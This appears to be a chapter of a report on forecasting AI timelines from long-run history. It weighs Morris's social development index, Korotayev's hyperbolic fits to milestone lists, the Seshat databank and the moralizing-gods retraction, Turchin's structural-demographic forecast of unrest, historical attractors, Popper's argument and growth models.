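These replies work for the question Morris built the index to answer, which was who led and when, but they don't help the forecast, which depends on how much each score grew between 1900 and 2000. Raising every Eastern score by 10% leaves the East's growth rate unchanged, so the test can't detect an error in that rate. If energy use alone is a fair substitute for the index, the East never catches up.

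### Fitting a curve to the gaps between milestones

Morris at least scores the same four traits at every date, whereas other writers measure the pace of history by listing its major turning points and timing the gaps between them. Kurzweil made charts of these gaps famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he put the Singularity in 2045. One of his charts uses Theodore Modis's list of 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov listed 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc.

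Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fitted the same kind of curve to both lists. He first converted each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes one-hundredth of a milestone per year. He then looked for the end date that made the rates fit a simple formula best. For Modis's list the result is

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year of the milestone. In other words, the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029. For Panov's list the constant is about 1.9 and the date is 2027. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but, as Korotayev points out, this curve is hyperbolic.

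The table compares some of the gaps in Modis's list with the formula.

| Milestone | Date | Years to next milestone | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion years ago | 570 million | 487 million |
| Farming | 11,000 years ago | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Fall of Rome, invention of zero | 560 CE | 901 | 715 |
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | 314 | 277 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 1775 | 125 | 124 |
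| Electricity, cars, aircraft | 1900 | 50 | 63 |
| Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 38 |

The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in both lists. But both cover billions of years, and on that scale a 25% error is barely visible.

Although the milestones span four billion years, the end date depends almost entirely on the last few gaps between them. Whether the curve ends in 2029 or 2929 makes no difference for a milestone a billion years ago, but it makes a great difference for one in 1950. Panov's last two milestones are in 1950 and 1991, 41 years apart. If each gap is the time left until the end date divided by 1.9, then 78 years were left in 1950, which puts the end date in 2028.

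### Would the gaps shrink anyway?

People know more about recent events and tend to find them more important, so a list of milestones may become denser towards the present even if history doesn't speed up. For example, even if notable events had always happened at a steady pace, someone making a list in 2000 might pick one from about 50 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 200, one from 400, and so on. The gap after each event would then be half the time left until 2000 (200 years for the event from 400 years ago), so the list would fit Korotayev's formula with a constant of 2 and an end date of 2000.

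The real lists look very much like this. Modis's milestones run from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago in 26 steps, so on average each is a little less than half as old as the one before. If recency alone produced this pattern, the end date would be 2000, the year Modis counts back from, but the fitted date is 2029. The fitted date may be later because it takes time to see which events mattered. Halving the age each time would have put a milestone around 1975, but Modis has none between 1950 and 1995.

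He also groups events more finely towards the present. He combines the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles in one milestone, 430 million years ago, but gives the computer age two. If he had divided the 220 million years after that milestone into five steps, the rate of change for that period would have been five times as high, far above the curve.

Comparing lists drawn up in different centuries would be the clearest way to separate recency from real acceleration. If the predicted singularity always falls shortly after the list was made, the date reflects the list-maker's viewpoint. Korotayev's survey of earlier attempts offers a little evidence of this kind. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated a singularity for 1921. Panov's method, applied to his own list soon after 2000, gave 2004. But a second calculation by Adams gave 2025, which was more than a century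 ahead and is close to the modern fits, so the evidence is mixed.

### Two lists that agree on the curve but not on the events

Korotayev was sceptical of the lists at first, and still has many complaints about which milestones they include and how they date them. He changed his mind about the pattern because Modis and Panov had worked independently. They didn't know of each other, and their original lists shared no sources. Modis used Western works in English, while Panov mostly used Russian ones. Even so, the two fits have nearly the same constant and exponent, and their end dates are two years apart.

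This shows that neither man copied the other and that the curve isn't one person's invention. But they made their lists within about a year of each other, so both looked back from the same point in time. They also agree much less about the events than about their spacing. Only one milestone has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev himself calls the match between them really weak. If the history of life had a few unmistakable turning points, two careful people should have found mostly the same ones. Since they chose different events and still got the same spacing, the spacing probably depends heavily on how people make such lists.

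Korotayev also cites von Foerster's population curve, which has almost the same form and also ends in 2027. The curve is better evidence of acceleration, because population counts don't depend on someone's choice of what to include, as lists of turning points do. But it covers only a tiny part of the four billion years, and Korotayev warns against taking the matching dates too seriously, because the match involves a large element of coincidence.

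### A turning point towards what?

Korotayev takes a singularity date as the point after which change slows, and he thinks the slowdown began a few decades before 2029. His main argument is that population growth also began to slow well before the end date of its curve. He also cites studies that find slower growth in technology and output. Panov and Modis came to expect a slowdown as well.

Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, takes the lists to mean that civilisation will reach a crucial fork around the middle of the century. He argues that societies survive only if their ability to restrain violence keeps up with the power of their tools, and he thinks the outcome depends on whether people can overcome the habit of dividing the world into friends and enemies. Like Morris, he expects either a breakthrough or a disaster. For both writers,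 the argument about what might happen is separate from the curve that supplies the date. As Korotayev points out, Panov's calculation didn't even give a mid-century date.

Nazaretyan is also struck that the great transitions seem to have followed a schedule despite meteorites, volcanoes and human free will. He infers that a deeper process drives evolution. But we would also expect the schedule to be unaffected by meteorites and volcanoes if its regularity came from the people making the lists.

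Taken literally, the formula for Modis's list implies that the next four milestones after the internet in 1995 should have arrived around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the Renaissance or the steam engine. Someone who believes in the acceleration could probably name four candidates, several of them from AI, while someone who expects a slowdown could reject them all. The lists have no rule for deciding who is right.

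## Cliodynamics: databases of past societies and forecasts of unrest

Morris scored two regions largely on his own judgement, and each list of milestones came from one person. In cliodynamics, the study of history with mathematical models tested on large historical datasets, many people make such judgements and publish their reasons. Peter Turchin, a population biologist who turned to history, proposed the name. He wants researchers to write rival explanations as models so that data can rule some out. Turchin and his colleagues have used this approach to look for regularities across ten thousand years and to predict political unrest in the United States.

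### How Seshat describes a society

The main source of data is Seshat: Global History Databank. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) explain how they built it. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each: one where centralised states appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each place, they identified the polity, or independent political unit, that controlled it at the turn of every century from the start of farming to just before industrialisation.

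Research assistants then recorded 51 facts about each polity, such as its population, the number of ranks in its army, whether it had professional judges, and the most advanced form of money it used. Archaeologists and historians guided the work and checked the entries. The analysis covered 414 cases. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) report in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* that these cases come from only 285 polities, so a long-lived state can appear several times.

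About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries were blank because nobody knows the answer. Turchin and colleagues warned that replacing unknown values with "absent" tends to bias the results. They used multiple imputation instead, which fills in the gaps several times with plausible values and repeats the analysis each time.

### One dimension for most of the differences

The team combined the 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts, and money. They expected these to vary along two dimensions, one for size and hierarchy and another for the rest.

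To find out, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the nine characteristics that captures the most variation between societies. The best sum would capture about a ninth of the variation if the characteristics were unrelated, and all of it if they rose and fell in perfect step. It captured 77.2%, and all nine characteristics contributed about equally. The database has grown since then, but the result has barely changed. Turchin's 2025 book, *The Great Holocene Transformation*, puts the figure at 79% for 536 polities, as Scheidel (2026) reports in *Toward a New Universal History?*.

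Turchin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds around the world. They left out one region at a time, used the others to estimate how the characteristics go together, and then predicted each characteristic of the omitted societies from their other characteristics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the predictions scored 0.62 overall. The score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had just eight cases to predict. The model was tested on unseen data, but from other places rather than later dates, so the results are little evidence of whether it can forecast.

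The 77% is also less surprising because, as Shin and colleagues point out, we would expect the nine characteristics to increase together. If someone measured the height, weight, shoe size and vocabulary of people from birth to adulthood, one dimension would capture most of the variation, because adults have more of everything than babies. Seshat similarly compares villages with empires. It doesn't measure other kinds of complexity, such as the elaborate marriage rules of the Aranda people in Australia, which Turchin and colleagues mention themselves. They reply that choosing variables biased towards one culture would have produced weaker correlations elsewhere. This is a good answer to the charge of Western bias, but it doesn't rule out that they chose variables that grow with size in every culture.

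The more relevant result for forecasters may be that many societies went through long periods of little change along this dimension, interrupted by sudden large increases. This resembles the stepwise picture of economic growth, though some flat stretches only mean that researchers have no evidence of change. The data stop before industrialisation, so they can't show whether the industrial revolution was another such step.

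### Size first, then writing and money

Shin and colleagues objected that a single dimension can hide the order in which things happen. In their example, points lie exactly on a regular wave. A straight line through them captures 98% of the variation but does not show the wave.

Shin and colleagues therefore examined the second component in the Seshat data, which accounts for another 6% of the variation. It is high for societies with a lot of writing, texts and money for their size, and low for large societies with little of these. As overall complexity rises, this component on average falls, then rises, then falls again. They conclude that societies first grow mainly in size, until they reach a "Scale Threshold". After that, societies mostly improve how they handle information, and once they pass an "Information Threshold" they can grow in size again.

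Japan's Kansai region illustrates the last step. It was just below the Information Threshold around 400 CE and had crossed it by 500, when its rulers were starting to register and directly control commoners. By 600 the region had a palace, a national treasury and a Chinese-style script, and its dominant clan had greatly expanded its territory.

Of the American societies in the sample, only the Inca crossed the Information Threshold. Shin and colleagues suspect that most of the others stayed small because they had no animals that could carry people or heavy loads, and so never needed writing. The Inca had llamas, but Scheidel, discussing Turchin's treatment of the case, doubts that llamas do much to explain such a huge empire.

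The pattern is plausible, but it rests on a fairly small sample without the Maya or the Aztecs, and on averages judged by eye. Shin and colleagues also found that the societies form two clusters. These appear to be a statistical artefact rather than conditions towards which societies gravitate, as researchers sometimes interpret such clusters. The artefact seems to arise partly because regions enter the database at different dates and levels of complexity.

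Seshat's data can't support the idea that AI, which is also a way of processing information, is the start of another phase of growth. The variables were designed for pre-modern societies, and Shin and colleagues warn that large societies may look alike only because they have reached the top of the scale.

### The retracted paper on moralizing gods

Seshat's most famous result concerned religion. The "Big Gods" hypothesis is that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers cooperate and so made large societies possible. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), Whitehouse, François and colleagues reported that such gods appeared only after a society had grown to about a million people, and that the belief therefore could not have caused the growth.

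*Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the data and code. Seshat listed moralizing gods as "unknown" for 490 of the 801 observations (61%). The code changed all of these to "absent", a step missing from the description of the method.

This decided the result because the unknown cases were mostly small societies without writing. Archaeologists can estimate a population from ruins, but they can rarely tell what people thought their gods would punish. In Hawaii, the first moralizing gods in the dataset date from the arrival of Europeans, who wrote the local beliefs down. The supposed date of the belief was therefore often just the date of the first written record, and writing tends to come with large societies. The data contained a known absence of moralizing gods before their first known presence in only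 one of the main test's twelve regions, and historians dispute even that case.

Beheim and colleagues then changed the assumption. When they moved the first appearance of moralizing gods back by a century, the finding reversed, and complexity grew almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. When they dropped the unknown cases, or handled them in two other standard ways, belief in these gods became likely in societies of well under a million people. Using their model, they estimated that the belief arose, on average, about 960 years before it was first recorded.

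The reanalysis doesn't establish that the gods came first either. Moralizing gods are known to have been absent in so few cases that a model that ignores the unknown cases will tend to predict them almost everywhere. It is safer to conclude that the order can't be determined from these data.

The original team at first rejected the criticism, calling the claimed reversal inaccurate in a reply posted within days, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*. Part of the dispute was about regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought moralizing gods from societies that were already complex. Beheim and colleagues repeated their test on the six regions where this had not happened and got a similar result.

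*Nature* accepted the critique about 21 months after Beheim's team had posted it online, and the original authors retracted their paper. In their notice, quoted by Retraction Watch (2021), they wrote that they should have labelled the earlier periods "absent" or "inferred absent" in the database rather than converting unknowns during the analysis. They maintained that their conclusions were still strongly supported. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much data was missing. The mistake is striking because Turchin and Whitehouse had both co-written the 2018 paper that warned against it.

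Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues published a replacement, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), with more data and a different statistical method. They again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), a reply to commentators, argues that warfare and productive farming drove both complexity and religion, and that neither directly caused the other.

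The new result may be right, but labelling a period "inferred absent" still requires someone to judge what an unrecorded society believed. Recording that judgement in the database is an improvement, because historians can then challenge each entry. *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* had already criticised the coding and found it unclear how far expert historians had been involved.

Few historians may be willing to do this checking. Scheidel, an ancient historian who sympathises with the project, looked up the twenty latest citations of Turchin's 2003 book on the rise and fall of states and found only one history paper, about Byzantium. He blames both sides for the lack of contact. He doesn't assess whether Turchin's findings are correct, but his article suggests that many entries will get less scrutiny than they need.

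### The forecast of unrest

Turchin's best-known prediction comes from a separate model and mostly modern data. In early 2010 *Nature* asked scientists what they expected from the next decade. Turchin replied that the United States and western Europe would probably go through a period of "growing instability".

He based this on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed to explain revolutions. In this theory, revolutions are like earthquakes in that pressure builds slowly and somewhat predictably, but the event that releases it is nearly impossible to foresee. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) sets out the model, in which pressure is the product of three factors.

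| Factor | How the model calculates it |
|---|---|
| Popular distress | (1 / relative wage) × share of people living in cities × share of people aged 20–29 |
| Competition within the elite | (1 / relative elite income) × (elite share of population / government jobs per person) |
| Weakness of the state | (national debt / GDP) × share of people who distrust the government |

The relative wage is the typical wage divided by GDP per person, so it falls when pay grows more slowly than the economy. The model assumes that when relative wages are low, more of the economy's output goes to those at the top and more people rise to join them. It uses this assumption in place of a direct count of the elite. Eventually there are too many aspirants for the available incomes and posts, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Wages therefore affect two of the model's three factors.

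Suppose workers' share of output falls from 60% to 48%, the elite grows by half relative to the population, and debt doubles relative to GDP. If nothing else changes, popular distress rises by 25%, elite competition by about 73% and state weakness by 100%. The formula multiplies the three, so the pressure indicator rises steeply when several trends coincide, in this case to more than four times its earlier level. The formula doesn't convert the indicator into a number of riots or deaths.

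The very short letter to *Nature* named the places, the decade and the direction of change. Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, written soon afterwards, quotes the trends the letter listed: stagnating or falling real wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, too many young people with advanced degrees, and exploding public debt. The forecast, as Turchin and Korotayev quote it, includes no measure of instability, minimum increase or probability, so it is less clear what would have counted as failure. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) says that he already had a full computer model in early 2010, but he did not publish its details until 2013.

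### How the forecast turned out

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against an international database of political events up to 2018. They counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots involving more than 100. In the United States, both became about ten times as frequent after 2010, from a very low level. Britain followed the same pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain.

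This is a success, and a better one than most of the long-run growth curves have achieved. Unrest had been falling for decades in these countries, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted continued calm. Turchin and Korotayev also finished their first version in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so their case did not depend on that year's events.

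But the forecast was loose enough that several different outcomes could have confirmed it. Demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. A rise in peaceful protest fits the word "instability" but is much milder than the revolutions and civil wars the theory was built to explain. The forecasters also chose the measures themselves, after the decade was nearly over. They checked their database against an independent record of American political violence, but that comparison ended in 2010, just before the increase they wanted to measure.

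The timing is also vague. Turchin wrote in *Entering the Age of Instability after Trump* (2016) that his model had indicated a peak "in the 2020s", and in *End Times* (2023) that the data had pointed to a spike in "the years around 2020". Fortune (2024) reported that he still saw a greater danger of a major outbreak of violence in the West than in Russia. A forecast that covers the rise in the 2010s and a peak at any time in the 2020s leaves few years in which it could fail.

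It is also hard to credit the success to this particular theory. Turchin had described spikes of American violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which he attributed to a separate fifty-year cycle. Turchin and Korotayev left this cycle out of the model, and they warn against forecasting by counting the years since the last outbreak. Yet someone who knew only those three dates would have predicted trouble around 2020 too. (That person would also have expected a spike in 1820, which never came.)

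The other countries add limited support. Earlier waves of unrest peaked at different times in different countries, but after 2010 unrest rose in all five countries together. Such close timing would be odd if each country's own wages, elites and debts determined when unrest broke out. A shared shock, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, would explain it more easily. Turchin and Korotayev grant that modern countries are too closely connected to count as independent cases. They had full models only for the United States and Britain, and the British one dates from 2017.

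To isolate the effect of structural pressure, researchers would need to compare countries where the indicator rose with similar countries where it didn't. The historical evidence also lacks this kind of comparison. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty studies of past crises, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and say the theory fits them well. But almost all the cases listed are crises, so they can't show how often pressure rose and no crisis followed.

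Zeng, Blank and Schroeder propose a rival model of similar trends in *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025). They agree with Turchin that inequality creates political tension, but they expect the main problem to be governments running short of money as populations age, which would strain public services without necessarily causing a political breakdown. They project that the working-age share of China's population will fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, compared with at most four in the United States, and they expect China to have the worst spending crisis.

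*A History of Possible Futures* (Turchin, Witoszek and colleagues, 2018) proposes a more rigorous method called multipath forecasting, which resembles a weather forecast made from many simulations. Researchers would use past crises to estimate how severe a new one might become and how quickly it might end, and would give each path a probability. They would then test the model on a separate set of past crises. Probabilities would make failures easier to recognise, but a test on crises alone couldn't measure false alarms. In September 2025 Georg Orlandi and Turchin published a structural-demographic analysis of Japan that runs to 2050, which may eventually provide another test.

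### What the pressure model implies for AI

None of the inputs to Turchin's pressure model is a technology, so the model, like the growth equation, can't by itself predict when advanced AI will arrive. Turchin told the interviewer Joe Walker, in *Peter Turchin — Why Societies Fall Apart*, that the evolution of technology is predictable "to a certain degree", but the 2010 forecast didn't depend on predicting it.

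The model is more useful for thinking about how AI might affect politics. If AI lets companies produce more without paying workers more, relative wages fall, which raises popular distress and, after a delay, elite competition. If governments replace officials with AI, elite aspirants have fewer posts to compete for. American workers' share of business output has already fallen to a record low, although it has not been established that AI is the cause. According to the model, further falls would increase both distress and elite competition.

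Turchin and Korotayev estimate that periods of high instability typically last 10 to 15 years. If the present one began around 2020, it would continue into the early 2030s, and AI developed in that time would arrive in countries with high debts, little trust in government and divided elites. Their governments might regulate AI badly, cut the public funding it depends on, or rush to build it to gain an advantage over rivals. The model doesn't indicate which is most likely, so even an accurate forecast of unrest wouldn't show whether to expect advanced AI sooner or later.

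## Does history have attractors that can be found?

Turchin expects spikes of political violence to recur, even though nobody can predict the events that trigger them. His expectation rests on the idea of an attractor, a state or pattern of behaviour that a system moves toward from many different starting points. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there if nudged. If you know the bowl's shape, you can predict where the marble will stop without knowing where it started. The top of an upturned bowl is not an attractor, because a marble balanced there rolls away at the slightest nudge and doesn't return.

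An attractor can also be a motion. A pendulum clock settles into the same swing after a large push or a fairly small one, because its mechanism replaces the energy lost to friction.

People who think history has attractors may mean that societies settle into a lasting condition, such as steady growth, or that history repeats a pattern, such as the rise and fall of states. Or they may mean that many routes lead to certain technologies, so that someone would have built a steam engine even if Britain had never existed. Only the claim about technologies would make advanced AI an attractor, since states could rise and fall forever without anyone building it.

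The best example of a lasting condition is the stationary state that preceded modern economic growth. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2018) estimates that it describes about 97% of recorded history, with growth that was slow and often reversed. Whenever incomes rose, for instance after a plague, population growth brought them back down, as Malthus argued. Someone in 1700 had thousands of years of evidence for this attractor, but the richest countries escaped it within two centuries.

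### Predicting the kind of behaviour but not the path

In *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*, Turchin grants that nobody can precisely predict events in human societies decades ahead. He thinks societies are almost certainly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into quite different outcomes. Weather is chaotic too. Meteorologists understand its physics but can't forecast it more than seven to ten days ahead, as Turchin (2011) points out in *Toward Cliodynamics*.

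In a toy model from ecology, some things stay predictable even when long-range forecasts fail. Let x be an insect population as a share of its maximum, and let next year's share be 4x(1 − x). If one population starts at 30% and another at 30.1%, they stay close for the first few years, but in the tenth year one is at 4% and the other at 62%. A counting error of 0.1 percentage points is therefore enough to ruin a ten-year forecast. But unless the insects have died out, their population always falls after a year above 75% and rises after a year below it.

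Turchin's example is the Lorenz attractor, a butterfly-shaped figure from a simplified model of moving air. The model's path circles one wing and then the other without ever repeating itself, and it stays close to the figure even if random shocks keep disturbing it. Similarly, Turchin argues that individuals can hasten or delay a peak in a society's fortunes, but "there will be a peak in one form or another". In a comment on his newsletter, he adds that if booms and busts alternate, a forecaster who knows that society is in a boom also knows that a bust is coming.

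He also argues that complexity doesn't rule out regular behaviour. Forests contain countless species, but the population of the larch budmoth, a caterpillar pest in the Swiss Alps, peaks every eight and a half years at 100,000 times its lowest density. History has regularities too. Turchin counted 65 empires that covered more than a million square kilometres before 1800, and over 90% of them lay in or beside the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. All but one of China's fourteen unifications began in the north. There are enough cases to take these patterns seriously, but they concern where large farming empires formed, not what comes after them.

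The argument is weakest where it assumes that society stays on the same attractor. If you replace the 4 in the insect model with a 2, the booms and busts die out and the population settles at half its maximum. A change in conditions can therefore remove a pattern that had always held. In *Cliodynamics and complexity*, Collins objects that apparent cycles in a complex system may be temporary, and that Turchin gives too little weight to trends such as the enormous rise in wealth since the industrial revolution. The industrial revolution changed the conditions, and advanced AI presumably would too, so Turchin's method is least reliable for the kind of change that AI forecasters want to predict.

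### Popper's argument and Turchin's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that discoveries make history unpredictable in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.
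3. Therefore, no society can scientifically predict the future course of its history.

The second premise is plausible because anyone who could state exactly what scientists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. The argument applies directly to advanced AI, whose arrival depends on discoveries not yet made. It applies much less to matters that new knowledge hardly affects. Popper accepted this limit in a passage quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, and he did not object to predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

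Turchin replies that the second premise is overstated, because discoveries depend on a society that is ready for them as well as on brilliant individuals. Scientists ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in 1865, but in 1900 three geneticists rediscovered it within two months of each other. Calculus and natural selection also had more than one discoverer. For technology, he points to the decades of progress under Moore's law.

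Moore's law is a good counterexample to the premise as Popper stated it. Engineers in 1980 could have predicted roughly how many transistors the chips of 2000 would hold without being able to describe those chips. People can therefore sometimes forecast the amount of progress without knowing what the discoveries will be. Popper would answer that Moore's law is a trend, and trends last only as long as the conditions that produce them. One of those conditions was a research effort that had to grow 18-fold to keep up the pace.

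Simultaneous discovery supports Turchin less well. When several people find the same thing independently, it was probably coming anyway, but that is little help in predicting the decade in which it will arrive. Someone who judged in 1865 that science was ready for genetics would have been 35 years early, which for AI is the difference between 2030 and 2065. We also can't tell from simultaneous discovery that an idea was ripe until people have discovered it. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers on the same day in 1876, but nobody could have used that fact beforehand to predict the date.

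The evidence for attractors is also patchy. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, but less common for other ideas. Simultaneous discoverers also share most of what they know. Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, a draft paper on chance in the history of technology, says the right question is therefore whether other cultures would eventually have made light bulbs if the West had never discovered electricity, not whether we would have them without Edison. Mokyr thinks those cultures basically would not have.

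### What happened many times and what happened once

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues the opposite, that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor. Its main historical evidence is that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, cities with street grids, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have an interest in the conclusion because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

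Such convergence has happened with farming, states and writing, which people in the Americas and the Old World invented separately. Vice's *What It Means That Humans Invented Farming Twice* reports researchers' view that farming was more or less inevitable once the Ice Age had ended. But rising seas had cut off four inhabited regions from one another, and the other two, mainland Australia and Tasmania, had none of the three inventions by 1500. The convergence probably depends on having enough people and suitable plants and animals. The timing also varied widely, with writing appearing in Mexico more than two thousand years later than in Mesopotamia.

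Even where farming took hold, it did so slowly. Morris (2022), in *Stop making sense*, notes that in the Near East domesticated plants took about three thousand years to go from under 20% of the plant remains at archaeological sites to over 80%, with many reversals. Cities could also disappear. Cahokia, on the Mississippi, had 15,000 people at its height and no permanent inhabitants by about 1400. But Morris adds that collapsed societies tend to become complex again within a few centuries if outsiders leave them alone. He suspects that North Americans would have done so by the nineteenth or twentieth century if Europeans hadn't arrived. This is the sort of evidence needed to show that history has an attractor, because the societies return to complexity after being disrupted.

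The industrial revolution, by contrast, happened only once, but we can't tell from this whether it was a fluke or was bound to happen somewhere. Factories and steamships spread from Britain so quickly that no other region had time to invent them independently, so we would see a single industrial revolution either way. The long wait beforehand is more informative. Several regions had states and writing for thousands of years without industrialising, so the date wasn't fixed even if industrialisation was inevitable.

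Mokyr goes further and argues that without the West humanity would probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. In his account, chance affects whether people acquire the relevant knowledge of nature, whether anyone turns it into a technique, and whether the economy adopts the technique. If he is right, AI was not inevitable in 1500. But the world now has digital computers and a large industry working on AI, so much of that contingency is in the past. An invention that was very unlikely as of 1500 can be very likely given the evidence available in 2026.

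*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Mechanize, gives examples of chance at the later two points. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but built no carts. Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Barnett and his co-authors could answer that people eventually adopt every technology with a large enough advantage. Drago objects that this claim can't be tested, because one can always say that a missing technology wasn't important enough or hasn't had enough time.

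The most convincing position lies between inevitability and chance. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, suspects that if history ran again, the major kinds of technology would tend to appear eventually, but with different timing, order and details. Chance can matter a lot because there are vastly more possible combinations of ideas than people can try, and an early lead tends to reinforce itself. But the laws of nature are the same for everyone, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. On this view, most histories might well reach AI, but that isn't enough to predict when it will arrive.

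### Only one world to observe

You can show that a bowl has an attractor by releasing marbles from different points on the rim and seeing that they settle in the same place. Historians can do something similar with empires, because there have been dozens of them, but not with the world as a whole, because there is only one. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, Popper explains that someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, can't learn from it that it will become a butterfly. People know about butterflies because they have seen many caterpillars grow up.

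A single history could be enough to reveal an attractor if it kept returning to similar conditions. A scientist who records one long path on the Lorenz attractor can learn its shape because the path repeatedly passes close to the same places. World output, by contrast, has passed most levels only once. Popper thought long-range prophecy was possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, where astronomers can predict eclipses. The world economy is fairly isolated, but it is not stationary or recurrent.

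The separate regions before 1500 are the nearest thing to repeated trials, but there were only four, and none industrialised before contact with the others. Trade and conquest have since joined them into one system. There are no completed cases of a worldwide transition driven by AI.

### Do small differences fade or grow?

We can also look for attractors in a growth model by comparing two economies that start at slightly different sizes. If the gap between them closes, the model has an attractor. In the growth equation g = s · y^B, a positive B makes the larger economy grow faster, so the gap widens.

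The table compares two economies that grow smoothly under the same equation, with B at 0.55. The first starts in 10,000 BCE and reaches infinity in 2047, and the second starts out 1% larger.

| Year | Lead of the economy that started 1% larger |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1% |
| 1 CE | 6% |
| 1500 | 26% |
| 1900 | 194% |
| 1981 | infinite |

If the Stone Age population had been 1% larger, or about 40,000 more people, the projected singularity would come 66 years earlier. If it had been 10% larger, the singularity would have come around 1430. Random shocks also shift the date, which is why Roodman's simulated histories reached infinity thousands of years apart.

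The equation therefore has no attractor at any finite size above zero. An economy of any size keeps growing, and its growth rate never settles. If economies also lose a fixed percentage of output each year, growth and loss balance at one size, but that balance is unstable. A slightly larger economy keeps growing, and a slightly smaller one shrinks towards zero.

Solow's model does the opposite. Suppose the workforce grows by 1% a year and technology by 2%, the economy invests 24% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and capital earns a third of all income. Output then grows steadily at 3%. If a war destroys half the capital, output falls by 21%. Investment is now larger relative to the remaining capital, so growth jumps to 4.6%. Output is still 10% below its prewar path after 13 years, but only about 1% below after 50. A forecaster interested in the next century could therefore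 ignore the war. Germany's and Japan's fast growth after 1950 similarly faded once they had caught up.

This steady path is a true attractor, but its 3% growth rate is the sum of two rates the modeller assumes, 1% for workers and 2% for technology. If AI made technology improve faster, growth would settle at a higher rate.

A fitted date for infinite output isn't evidence that AI is an attractor of history. Every curve with a positive B goes to infinity, which no economy can reach, and the same would happen if y stood for people, as it did in 1960. If the equation were true, the date would be largely accidental, because it would depend on how many people happened to be alive at the end of the Ice Age.

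Nazaretyan nevertheless infers attractors from such a date. He describes three possible paths beyond the mid-century singularity: decline towards a lifeless planet, a long period at the present level of complexity, and a rise to a higher level at which intelligence might shape the cosmos. He admits it is hard to tell whether the last two exist. None of the three appears in the fitted curve. The list also can't be proved wrong, because complexity can only fall, stay level or rise.

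## From a growth curve to a date for AI

Neither the growth equation nor the data behind it contains AI. To get from a curve for gross world product (GWP) to a date for AI, a forecaster has to add several claims:

1. Growth will accelerate at about the time the curve indicates.
2. Advanced AI, and not something else, will cause the acceleration.
3. The delay between AI and faster growth will be short, or at least predictable.

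If a forecaster gives each of the three claims an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, the chance that all three hold is 51%. The date for AI also depends on how long after AI the faster growth comes. Roodman's model has a median date of 2043 for growth of 30% a year. A two-year delay would put AI's arrival in 2041, while a thirty-year delay would put it in 2013, which has already passed.

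### Collapse, another cause, or a long delay

Growth may never accelerate. Ian Morris thinks forecasters should study long trends and also the forces that can break them, since many societies have stagnated or declined for centuries. He told 80,000 Hours the story of a turkey that finds its corn every morning for 300-odd days and concludes that all is well, until the farmer kills it at Thanksgiving. A longer record of feedings wouldn't have helped the turkey, which needed to know why farmers keep turkeys.

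Roodman expects some mixture of boom and collapse, and gives an AI dystopia as one example of collapse. In that case, AI would have arrived, but someone watching only GWP would see a decline.

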